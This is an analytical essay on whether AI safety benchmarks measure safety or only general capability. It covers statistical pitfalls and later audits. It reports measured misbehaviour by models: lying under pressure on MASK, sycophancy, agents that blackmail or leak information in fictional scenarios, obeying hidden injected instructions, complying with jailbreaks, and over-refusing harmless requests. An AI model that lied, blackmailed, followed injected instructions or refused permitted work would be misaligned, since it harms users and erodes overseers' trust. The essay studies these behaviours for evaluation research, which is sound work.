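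A second measure helps because scores on two tests of the same concept should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other concepts (discriminant validity). Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes when it can use tools, with a separate jailbreak test. The two correlated at 0.72 even after the researchers controlled for their measure of knowledge. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so their scores should correlate, and differences in the models' knowledge are unlikely to explain the correlation.

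### Removing capability from a correlation

The usual way to remove a third measure is a partial correlation. For two alignment scores x and y and a capability measure z, it is

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

The product in the numerator is the correlation that x and y would have if capability were their only link. The denominator rescales what remains, because removing capability also removes much of the variation in each score.

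Suppose two alignment scores correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.85 each with capability. Capability alone would give them a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, so the partial correlation is

(0.80 − 0.7225) / (1 − 0.7225) = 0.28

Before the adjustment, the two scores shared 64% of their variation (0.80²). Afterwards, they share about 8% of the variation that the capability measure doesn't account for.

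When the correlations are this high, the partial correlation is very sensitive to small changes in them. It would be 0.44 if both scores had correlated with capability at 0.80 instead of 0.85, and −0.05 if both had correlated at 0.90.

Wang and colleagues rank the models on all three measures, use the capability ranks to predict the ranks on each of the other two, and correlate the prediction errors.

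### Controlling for too little

A partial correlation removes only the part of capability that the researchers measured. Suppose the two alignment scores in the example above, which correlate at 0.80, have only capability in common. Each must then correlate with true capability at about 0.894, since 0.894² = 0.80. If 10% of the variation in the capability measure is noise, the observed correlations with capability fall to 0.894 × √0.90, or about 0.85, as in the example. The partial correlation is then about 0.28, although the correct value is zero.

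*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) uses ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings, both of which rise on hot days, to illustrate the problem. In simulated data for 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, left a correlation of 0.33. Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a spurious link in 92% of the runs.

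More data doesn't help, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In one of their scenarios, with 30 observations, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 12% of the time. In another, with 30,000 observations and an equally noisy control, the rate was 76%, even though the underlying correlations were weaker.

Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that false alarms are most common when the measures are moderately noisy. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* disputes this and treats the pattern as an artefact, based on derivations that let the predictor and the control have different amounts of noise. If that is right, reducing the noise in a capability measure should reduce false alarms, even when the measure starts out very noisy.

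A capability measure can also omit relevant abilities. Wang and colleagues warn that MMLU and GPQA test static knowledge rather than planning or tool use. If two safety tests both require tool use, their scores could still correlate after adjusting for measured capability because some models use tools better than others. A capabilities score from twelve varied tests is less prone to this problem than one from two knowledge tests, but all twelve tests in the 2024 study were ordinary question-and-answer or text-completion tasks.

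### Controlling for too much

Researchers can also remove part of the effect they want to measure by controlling for something that capability itself improves. A possible example is a model's self-consistency, meaning how stable its stances are when someone asks about the same topic in different words. More capable models may well be more consistent, and consistency may in turn raise their alignment scores. Self-consistency would then be a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect, and controlling for it would remove the part of capability's effect that passes through it.

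Suppose a more capable model scores 8 points higher on an alignment test, and 6 of those points come from answering more consistently. In a regression that controls for consistency, the estimated effect of capability is only 2 points. If greater consistency still added 6 points but the model's other differences lowered its score by 4, the model would really score 2 points higher, yet the estimated effect in the same regression would be a loss of 4.

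*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mistake can exaggerate or reverse effects, although researchers often assume it only makes them look smaller. In the paper's simulated example, more education raises the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Education also reduces smoking, and smoking raises the risk. Controlling for smoking removes this protective path and raises the estimate to 13 points.

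Smit and colleagues stress that whether controlling for capability is over-control depends on the question. If the question is whether a new model is more honest than the old one, an improvement that came through capability still counts, and controlling for capability would hide it. Capability is the right control for measuring differential safety progress. A developer could truthfully report that a model had become safer without having made any differential progress.

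The choice of models can also act as a control. If a panel included only models that were either very capable or unusually safe, the less capable ones would tend to be safe, and the two properties would correlate negatively even if they were unrelated among models in general. The commenter on the forum post raised a related worry, that a designer could lower a benchmark's capabilities correlation by including more models with special safety training.

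### How much 26 models can show

Even for the right question, the estimate may be imprecise. Fisher's approximation gives a rough margin of error. It converts a correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent models. With r = 0.40 and n = 26, z is 0.42 and the standard error is 0.21. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.68.

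A benchmark exactly at the 2024 study's 40% cutoff could therefore be almost unrelated to capability, or as strongly correlated with it as two capability tests typically are with each other. A correlation of 0.80 has a narrower interval, from 0.60 to 0.91. With 26 models, the partial correlation of 0.28 in the example would have an interval from −0.13 to 0.61. Estimates from fewer models are less reliable. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores in seven models, but it vanished when they had 18.

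All these intervals assume that the models are independent, which they aren't. The 2024 panel included eight Qwen1.5 models, and models from the same family usually share training data and methods. *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024) found that models from the same family tended to cluster in their results across safety tasks, as did bilingual models that shared languages.

Statisticians have the same problem with clustered test questions, such as several questions about one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a correction under which a cluster counts as fewer independent observations the more strongly its scores are correlated. If the scores are uncorrelated, each question counts as one observation, and if they are perfectly correlated, the whole cluster counts as one.

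A common way to estimate the number of independent observations in clustered data is to divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the cluster size and ρ is how similar the members of a cluster are. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, has 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, or about 25 per prompt. Although ρ was only 0.171, the divisor was 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. The researchers say their confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide.

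The 26 chat models come from eight developers, so m averages 3.25. With an invented similarity of 0.5, the divisor would be about 2.1, and the panel would be equivalent to about 12 independent models. The interval around a correlation of 0.40 would then run from −0.23 to 0.79. The shortcut is meant for averages, so this is only a rough guide for correlations.

A more direct method is to resample whole developers instead of single models and see how much the correlation changes. Wang and colleagues did this for the correlation of 0.72 they found between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test across 19 models from eight developers, and got an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Fisher's approximation, which treats the models as independent, would have given a narrower interval of 0.38 to 0.89.

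Models from the same family are still useful, because comparing a large and a small model trained in the same way is a fairly clean test of the effect of size. A correlation across families may not hold within them. Linguists have the same difficulty with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) reports a clear correlation across language families between the types of affix and adposition (such as prepositions) that a language uses. Within families, the estimated correlation was 0.50, but its interval ran from −0.67 to 0.98, so it is unclear whether the link holds there at all.

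One of the 2024 study's co-authors accepted much of this in a reply to the commenter. They wrote that the method makes most sense for models built with the same mix of techniques, or even from one family, and that the correlations don't show causation. But a single family rarely has enough models for a precise estimate.

### The slope objection

Another commenter objected to the choice of correlation as the measure. A developer can advertise a safety score only if it rises noticeably, and a correlation doesn't show how much it rises. For an ordinary correlation r, the slope of the line through the data is

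slope = r × (spread of the safety score / spread of the capability score)

Suppose scores on one benchmark have a standard deviation of half a point and correlate with capability at 0.9, while scores on another have a standard deviation of 10 points and correlate at 0.6. A model one standard deviation more capable would gain 0.45 points on the first benchmark and 6 on the second. The gain is much larger on the benchmark with the lower correlation. Rank correlations don't show this difference at all, because they ignore the size of the gaps between scores.

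Ren and colleagues had already partly considered slope. A diagram in their preprint marks benchmarks with both a high correlation and a high slope as open to safetywashing, and the text describes ETHICS as having a high slope and MACHIAVELLI a low one. But the 40% threshold uses only the correlation. A co-author replied that they had not thought closely about which measure was better and had mainly wanted one that was comparable across benchmarks.

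The spread of scores across models also matters. If weak and strong models score about the same, a method aimed at the safety property may produce a gain that stands out clearly, even when the correlation with capability is high. But scores may also bunch together because the test is too easy or too crude, in which case no method will move them much. It would be best to publish the spread with the correlation, which takes no extra work.

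### The bitter lesson argument

Ren and colleagues also use the correlations to advise researchers on what to work on. They call this a "bitter lesson" argument, after an older observation that as computation becomes cheaper, AI methods that make good use of more of it overtake methods designed for a fixed amount. They argue that developers will keep making models more capable, so any safety property that improves with capability will improve anyway, and safety researchers should work on the problems that scale won't solve. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* adds that if AI systems come to automate AI research, there may be little computation to spare for safety, and it would be a mistake to use it on goals that amount to making models smarter.

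This advice is sensible if its premises hold. The most important premise, that the benchmark "meaningfully captures a desired safety property", appears in the preprint only in parentheses. A high correlation with capability can't establish that premise. If capability causes the property, researchers can reasonably rely on scaling to improve it, but if the test merely measures capability, rising scores are no evidence about the property, and the problem may need more work than before.

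GPQA scores, for example, correlate highly with general capability. We can infer from this that future models will answer more science questions correctly, but not that people will find them easier to supervise.

Honesty is a more worrying case. The MASK results, published in 2025, suggest that making models larger will not solve the problem, subject to the caveat about how that test scores weak models. Anyone who took TruthfulQA as a test of honesty in 2024 could have concluded that it would. Ren and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that tests of misconceptions fail to isolate dishonest behaviour. They also concede in a footnote to the forum post that a benchmark highly correlated with capability may fail to capture how a property could diverge from capability. They still regard the correlation as the right starting point.

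The argument also depends on the correlation lasting. According to the same footnote, TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to scale in weaker models than it later became, and sycophancy may change in the same way. In 2024, more capable models were more sycophantic, which makes sycophancy a priority under the bitter lesson argument. If that prediction is right, it will eventually stop being one. In the comments, a co-author said they don't claim the correlations will persist in more capable models or in models with new safety techniques. That is reasonable for a study of benchmarks, but it weakens the advice, which is about future models.

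Even a lasting correlation may partly reflect safety work. The chat models in the panel were trained to be helpful and, in many cases, harmless. If developers skipped that training because a property appeared to improve by itself, it might stop improving. The forum post suggests leaving the highly correlated properties to capabilities researchers, but that is safe only if those researchers keep doing whatever produced the correlation.

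A high correlation also doesn't show that a property will improve enough. Models could become steadily more reliable while the tasks people give them become more dangerous at a faster rate. The preprint makes a similar point about overall risk: greater capability may make models more truthful, but it also makes them more useful to someone planning an attack.

Finally, the argument doesn't cover every benchmark. The forum post says the study is about "hill-climbing" benchmarks, which researchers try to improve their scores on, and not "diagnostic" ones, which check whether a model has reached some level of capability. A diagnostic test of whether a model can help build a weapon should track capability, and a low correlation would be a reason to doubt the test. This exemption is fair, but it depends on how people use the test. If a developer reports a higher score on a diagnostic test as progress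 in safety, the original objection applies in full.

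## Later audits of safety benchmarks with newer models

A safety test should agree more closely with tests that share its aim than with other tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, published by Desai, Truong and colleagues in September 2026, checked this across 17 capability benchmarks, 39 safety benchmarks and 53 models. The models range from Llama 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, some of them much newer than those in the 2024 set.

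The researchers gave each benchmark a label, such as "reasoning" or "refusal", based mostly on what its designers say it measures. There are four capability labels and seven safety labels.

The audit dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis because four no longer separated the best models from the middling ones and four ranked models by how well they kept to the answer format. In one of the latter four, the instructions were to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route such as "west north". Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong.

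### Safety tests with the same label often disagree

Capability tests with the same label consistently correlated with each other, but safety tests didn't. Many pairs of refusal tests had correlations near or below zero, as did many pairs of bias tests and of tests for recognising harmful content. On average, the correlation between tests with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. This difference was 0.21 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among the 26 later ones, so old, weak models don't explain it.

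Apart from summarisation tests, capability tests correlated about as well across categories (a reasoning test with a knowledge test, for example) as within them, as one would expect if general capability drives scores on all of them.

When two bias tests disagree, one of them may be a poor test, or "bias" may cover several properties. Desai and colleagues stress the second possibility. A model could treat loan applicants equally and still prefer stereotyped sentences. Either way, a good score on one bias test is weak evidence that a model will do well on another. Disagreement between tests also affects averages. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages scores from six tests of high-risk behaviour. If such tests rank models differently, the overall ranking depends heavily on which ones the index includes.

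### One trait or two?

These correlations use only each model's total score. Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers, with a method from educational testing called item response theory. In the simple version they used, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is how much the model has of the trait being tested and b is the difficulty of the question. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. When θ is higher by 1, the chance is 73%.

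For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them in two ways, either giving each model one trait value, θ, for both benchmarks or giving it a separate θ for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate θs predict the hidden answers much better than a shared one, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

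Using two traits improved AUC by 0.012 on average for capability tests with the same label and by 0.032 for safety tests with the same label. An improvement of 0.032 is small, and means that the predictions put about three more pairs of answers in every hundred in the right order. For ethics tests paired with capability tests, the improvement was also 0.012. By this measure, an ethics test has more in common with a test of mathematics or medicine than two safety tests with the same label typically have with each other.

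The gap was also low, at 0.016, for tests of unsafe behaviour paired with capability tests. The unsafe-behaviour group contains the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP, a sycophancy test and a set of questions about advanced AI risks. Like scores on the privacy tests, its scores correlate negatively with capability, so the researchers reversed them before fitting a shared trait.

Desai and colleagues also report that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability tests than with safety tests under other labels. The difference averages only 0.04 when the signs of the correlations are ignored. This shows that the safety labels don't clearly separate these tests from capability tests, but it doesn't show that the tests measure only capability. The researchers didn't remove the effect of general capability before comparing the safety tests, although they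 suggest doing so in future by subtracting the first principal component.

The two kinds of analysis sometimes give conflicting results. Scores on CALM, a bias test, have a correlation of 0.57 with scores on a test of whether two database entries describe the same thing. But separate traits predict the individual answers much better than a shared one, with a gap of 0.063. Two tests can evidently rank models similarly while measuring different traits, which is a reason for caution about any capabilities correlation computed from total scores alone.

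Refusal and over-refusal had the largest gap of any two labels, also about 0.06. Refusal tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, and over-refusal tests measure how often it refuses harmless ones. Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. Desai and colleagues treat the two as distinct concepts, but a single trait running from permissive to cautious could produce the same pattern. A shared θ can only raise both scores or lower both, so it fits poorly when scores on two tests move in opposite directions. The trade-off was weaker among newer models (−0.30, against −0.51 for older ones), so developers may be getting better at teaching models to refuse selectively.

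### The influence of the test's format

A shared format can make tests agree even when they are meant to measure different things. In one set of comparisons, Desai and colleagues found that gender and race bias scores from the same benchmark agreed far better, by 0.72 on average, than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. If the tests measured two separate kinds of bias, gender scores from different benchmarks should match.

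One audit included a regression that predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlate from whether they share a concept and whether they share a format. With formats divided only into tests marked by a language model and all others, format had a coefficient of 0.526 and concept had one of −0.058. The regression can't separate the two effects well, because all the tests marked by a language model concern refusal or over-refusal. Better evidence for the effect of format comes from a single case, a refusal benchmark with multiple-choice questions. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of the other refusal tests.

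### A bias test that behaves like a reasoning test

BBQ, one of the bias tests in the 2024 study, has a bias score and an accuracy score, and developers usually report the accuracy. Desai and colleagues checked whether accuracy belongs with the other bias tests. They took its average correlation with reasoning tests, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with bias tests. The difference was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy is more closely correlated with reasoning tests than with bias tests.

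In one BBQ question, for example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype or may just be reasoning badly, and the accuracy score is the same in either case. The score also includes BBQ's unambiguous questions, which only require careful reading.

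DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias test, gave a similar result (0.14) for knowledge. The test has a model judge whether a described person earns more than $50,000 a year and compares the answers across race and gender. A model with more knowledge of income inequality may give answers that differ more between groups, which would lower its fairness score.

This relabelling test is fairly easy to pass, because the bias tests agree so little with each other that almost anything that correlates with capability would look closer to reasoning than to them. But OR-Bench, a safety test that measures over-refusal, stayed clearly closer to its own label than to reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, with differences between −0.52 and −0.62.

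### Four tests of agent safety

Most of these benchmarks test a model's answers to questions, but an agent uses tools to carry out tasks and can do harm through its actions. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability by averaging the standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA.

The four benchmarks test different things. R-Judge shows a model the record of an agent's actions and asks whether they were unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks with several steps and measures how much it completes. Only five models have AgentDojo results, too few for a useful comparison. The other three ranked the same 18 models very differently, as these five show:

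| Model | R-Judge: harmless records recognised | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harmful work not completed | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 30.4% |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 77.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 40.2% |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 44.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best AgentHarm score and the worst R-Judge score of the 18 models. AgentHarm doesn't distinguish refusing a harmful task from trying and failing, so a small model may look safe because it fails at the tasks it attempts. This is the reverse of safetywashing, since a more capable model could score worse without attempting harmful tasks more often.

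Incompetence also affects InjecAgent scores, because the main score excludes cases where the scoring program couldn't use the model's output. The share of usable output ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models and correlated with capability at 0.55.

#### How to score 0.690 without reading the question

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

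F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690.

Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than the program, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored 0.702, barely more than the program. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would give the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

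Whether R-Judge looks like a capability test also depends on which score is used. F1 correlates with MMLU at 0.76, but specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly identifies, correlates at only 0.16. TruthfulQA's marking rules had a similar effect in the 2024 study. If a developer reports an R-Judge result without naming the score, readers cannot tell which correlation applies.

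#### A trade-off that vanished

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge specificity and safety on AgentHarm in their first seven models, but with 18 models it was +0.02. The negative correlation would have been easy to explain, because models that refuse harmful tasks might also be more likely to judge harmless behaviour to be unsafe.

When the researchers drew random sets of seven models from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, which is about what chance would produce if the two scores were unrelated. The estimate from all 18 models was also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer at a time was left out. Specificity's correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20.

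#### Capability helps with tasks, but not clearly with safety

Wang and colleagues compared capability with three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks. One was success in 40 simulated customer-service tasks, which correlated with capability at +0.60. Another was safety in fictional scenarios where an agent has a reason to blackmail someone or leak information. This correlated with capability at −0.44, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini did so in 1%.

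The correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour is weak evidence on its own, because its 95% interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09. There is stronger evidence that capability, which predicted task success, didn't predict good behaviour in the same way. Across the 20 models with both results, the two correlations differed by 1.00, and the interval for that difference (0.49 to 1.48) excludes zero.

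When the researchers later doubled the panel by adding 19 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. Among the added models alone, it was +0.07. It also differed between companies, from +0.71 for Anthropic's five models to −1.00 for Mistral's four. These samples are tiny, but the results make it seem unlikely that there is a general law that more capable models misbehave more, or that they misbehave less.

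The third outcome, jailbreak safety, measured whether a model complied with 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three well-known attack templates. The adjusted correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and this test is the strongest in the audit.

The correlation shows agreement about a single behaviour, compliance with harmful requests. If it reflected general safety, AgentHarm should also have predicted good behaviour in the blackmail scenarios, where nobody asks for harm, but its adjusted correlation there was only +0.13. Resistance to hidden instructions, measured by InjecAgent, had an adjusted correlation of +0.21 with jailbreak safety, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this panel. A buyer who relied on AgentHarm would learn very little about whether a malicious web page could hijack a model.

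The agreement itself seems fairly robust. AgentHarm scores were unrelated to how often models refused harmless requests, so the link probably doesn't come from models that refuse everything. Replacing the AgentHarm score with refusal rates judged by a different company's model gave a correlation of +0.67. Missing data are a bigger concern. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result, and when Wang and colleagues tried every possible pair of scores for them, the correlation ranged from +0.46 to +0.78. At the low end, the interval based on resampling developers included zero.

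### MASK: separating honesty from accuracy

The MASK honesty benchmark, by Ren and colleagues, controls for capability in its scoring. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public, and each concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

The researchers use six kinds of prompts to pressure the model to say something false, including requests to invent statistics and drafts containing a falsehood for the model to continue. To establish what the model believes, they ask about the claim three times in most examples, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They count a response as a lie only if it clearly states something that contradicts that belief.

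Suppose a model consistently answers that the poverty rate was above 5% but writes a press release claiming it was below 5%. Its usual answer is accurate, since the true rate was 11.4%, but it lied in the press release. A model that wrongly believes the rate was below 5% and writes that in the press release is inaccurate but honest.

A language model reads the replies and records which answer each one commits to. The final verdicts matched the researchers' own labels 86.4% of the time on 150 hand-marked examples. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether its statement had been a lie, and its answers matched the verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

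#### Does honesty fall as models grow?

The correlation of −59.9% between training computation and honesty rests on a score that is simply 100% minus the share of lies. Evasive replies therefore count in the model's favour, as do examples without a consistent belief, and this helps weak models most:

| Model | Explicitly honest | Lies | Neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |
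| Llama 2 7B Chat | 27.5% | 21.5% | 51.0% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |

Llama 3.2 1B lies least of all the models tested, so it has the best honesty score, but it is explicitly honest less often than any other model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is explicitly honest most often. (The paper's main text gives 46% as the maximum for leading models, slightly below the 47.6% in its full results.)

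Across the 32 models in the full results, the correlation between accuracy and honesty depends on how honesty is scored. The rank correlation is about −0.55 using the honesty score, but about +0.10 if only explicitly honest answers count. More accurate models lied more often but told the truth under pressure about as often as the others. They evaded the question or gave inconsistent answers less often.

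Ren and colleagues made a related correction, excluding examples where the model had no belief. The correlation between computation and honesty stayed negative but became weaker. On a stricter score, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts, the same correction left no correlation. The benchmark's announcement, *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, states that honesty "does not correlate with general capability". That claim fits the corrected ten-attempt result better than the headline figure of −59.9%.

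The safest conclusion is that scaling didn't make these models more honest. Whether it made them less honest depends on the measure. To estimate how many lies people will receive, it makes sense to count every lie, including those a smaller model couldn't have told because it lacked the knowledge. The corrected score is a better measure of a model's tendency to lie about what it knows, and it provides only weak evidence that honesty declined.

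Honesty can also change while a model's size stays the same. A system prompt asking for honest answers raised the honesty score of Llama 2 7B by 12.2 points. Shifting the internal representations of Llama 2 13B toward those it produces when told to be honest raised its score by 13.1 points. Neither method came close to eliminating lies, but a benchmark for differential progress ought to detect gains like these.

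Later MASK results also vary more between models than scale would suggest. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives Meta's programming model about 45% for honesty, similar to most of the other models it compares, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached 88.3%. In the Dutch evaluation *From Values to Benchmarks*, Mistral Small 24B scored 0.41 for honesty, while the newer and more factually accurate Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Medium scored 0.21. A developer's training choices can evidently raise or lower honesty by a large amount.

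### Which of the 2024 correlations held?

No later study repeated the 2024 one with only the models changed. The tests, prompts and panels differ, so comparing the direction and rough strength of the correlations makes more sense than comparing their exact values.

Truthfulness is the clearest case of a lasting correlation with general capability. Following an earlier collection of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues label TruthfulQA "knowledge" and group it with MMLU and two other exam-like tests. For pairs of tests in this group, using two traits instead of one improved the predictions by only 0.002, the smallest gap they report for any label. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) adds a reason why the link was once weaker. In base models, reasoning and truthfulness moved in opposite directions below a certain scale and rose together above it. All the current frontier models the paper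 covers are above that scale.

Moral knowledge also still correlates with capability, judging by the ethics results in the same audit. Hazardous knowledge correlates with capability in the same direction as in 2024, but the scores have become harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and Desai and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A very capable model can now appear to know little biology because its developer trained it not to answer. If such refusals become common, WMDP will measure both knowledge and willingness to answer, and its correlation with capability will weaken even though the models know as much as before.

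Models can gain hazardous knowledge without getting better at refusing harmful requests. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, scores on WMDP's chemistry questions rose slightly over a year, while refusals of harmful chemistry requests hardly improved. Only 30% of the models refused more than 80% of those requests, and a quarter refused fewer than 40%.

The relationship between capability and jailbreak resistance may have changed. In 2024, more capable chat models were somewhat easier to jailbreak. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the correlation between capability and jailbreak safety was +0.08 with 21 models and +0.34 with 41, and the interval for the larger set (0.03 to 0.60) just excludes zero. Newer models may resist better because developers trained them harder against attacks, but the audit also used different attacks, based on three published templates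 that developers can prepare for. The difference between the 21-model and 41-model results could also be chance.

Even the positive correlation is low by the standard of the 2024 study, and jailbreak resistance still depends heavily on the developer. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that, on a test with 31 jailbreak methods, 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100 and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80.

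#### Sycophancy

Scores for resisting sycophancy had a strong negative correlation with capability in 2024, meaning that more capable models tended to give in to users more. The later evidence is mixed, partly because researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, agreeing with the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image. As an example of the third, a model might absolve a user who describes a quarrel in which an online community judged them to be at fault. *PARROT* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark in which scores on four kinds of sycophancy test correlated with each other at less than 0.3, so a link between capability and one kind may well not hold for the others.

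A model's accuracy can distort the first kind of test. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and drops 18 of those answers under pressure, while another answers 40 correctly and drops 12. Counting reversals over all 100 questions would make the more accurate model look more sycophantic, even though it dropped 20% of its correct answers and the other dropped 30%.

*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) avoids this by counting only questions that the model first answered correctly. It compares six languages within each model and finds that models were often more likely to abandon correct answers in the languages they were better at. On MMLU questions, the correlation between accuracy and abandoning correct answers was 0.83 for both a Llama and a GPT model. The way questions were selected could partly explain this. In a weak language, a model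 gets mostly the easy questions right, and it is presumably least likely to abandon those answers. In a strong language, it also gets harder questions right, and it may abandon those answers more easily.

Studies comparing models are small. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models and finds no sign that more capable ones resist pressure better. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, gave way to pressure in 18.0% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 13.0%. GPT-4.1's lower figure isn't good evidence of independence, because the model had a 92.5% bias towards judging claims true before anyone applied pressure and so had little room to agree more.

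*SycoPhantasy* (2026), by contrast, found that sycophancy fell steeply with size in small open models that score pictures of fantasy characters, with a correlation of −0.96. The reported p-value implies that only six models were tested. The paper also counts a score as sycophantic when the picture doesn't support it, so larger models may seem less sycophantic simply because they see the picture better, which would be a gain in capability labeled as safety.

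Measured sycophancy also depends on how the user phrases the challenge. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites one experiment in which asking "are you sure?" reversed 46% of answers across ten models, and another in which phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion changed measured sycophancy substantially. Because tests differ this much, results from six models can't confirm or overturn the 2024 result. The unsafe-behaviour tests in Desai and colleagues' much larger panel still correlate negatively with capability. One of them measures sycophancy, but the group also includes WMDP, where a negative correlation is expected anyway.

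## How developers report safety scores

The overlap between safety scores and capability becomes a practical problem when developers offer the scores as evidence of safety. They do this mostly in release papers and in system cards or model cards, which are published with a new model and describe its tests and risks.

### From accusation to description

In *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Adam Scholl (2022) proposed the word as a counterpart to greenwashing. His example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which by his account spent little on a butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. He argued that as AI alignment attracted more money, more people would have a reason to make their projects look more useful to alignment than they were. He thought this had already begun, and cited a new company that trained models to operate other software and called this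 work the "safest path to general intelligence". The word was older than his post, and one commenter remembered hearing it often in 2018 among people who worked on AI ethics.

Scholl uses "safetywashing" mainly as an accusation. Ren and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for presenting capability gains as safety progress, "intentionally or not". A company that funded a small safety institute purely to improve its reputation would fit Scholl's meaning but not theirs, because it wouldn't be presenting a capability gain as safety progress. A researcher who sincerely mistook a higher TruthfulQA score for greater honesty would fit only theirs. The contrast isn't absolute, since Scholl allowed that some greenwashing comes from people who earnestly care about the environment.

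A critic who uses "safetywashing" as an accusation needs evidence about the developer's motives, but one who uses it as a description only has to show that the developer claimed a safety gain and that greater capability could have produced the score.

Dan Hendrycks, who later contributed the idea for the 2024 study, replied to Scholl's post by proposing a questionnaire instead, in which researchers explain how their paper reduces catastrophic risk from AI. Another commenter expected researchers to treat it as box-ticking. A correlation may appeal partly because it is harder to explain away.

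### Three suggested causes

Ren and colleagues name three sources of safetywashing: association with safety teams, public relations and grant applications. All three are plausible, but the study has no data on how common they are.

They claim that some papers count as safety research only by association, because of who wrote them and how they are framed. The closest they come to evidence is citing two papers on mathematical performance to show how far the meaning of "scalable oversight" has drifted. A fairly easy direct test would be to remove the authors' names from a set of papers and ask readers which ones are about safety.

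The study's public relations claim is that companies report safety metrics correlated with general capability to look responsible, especially under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. It supports this claim with an example, Google DeepMind's use of the bias test BBQ. The example is good evidence that companies report such metrics but poor evidence of why, since a developer might report a benchmark simply because other developers do.

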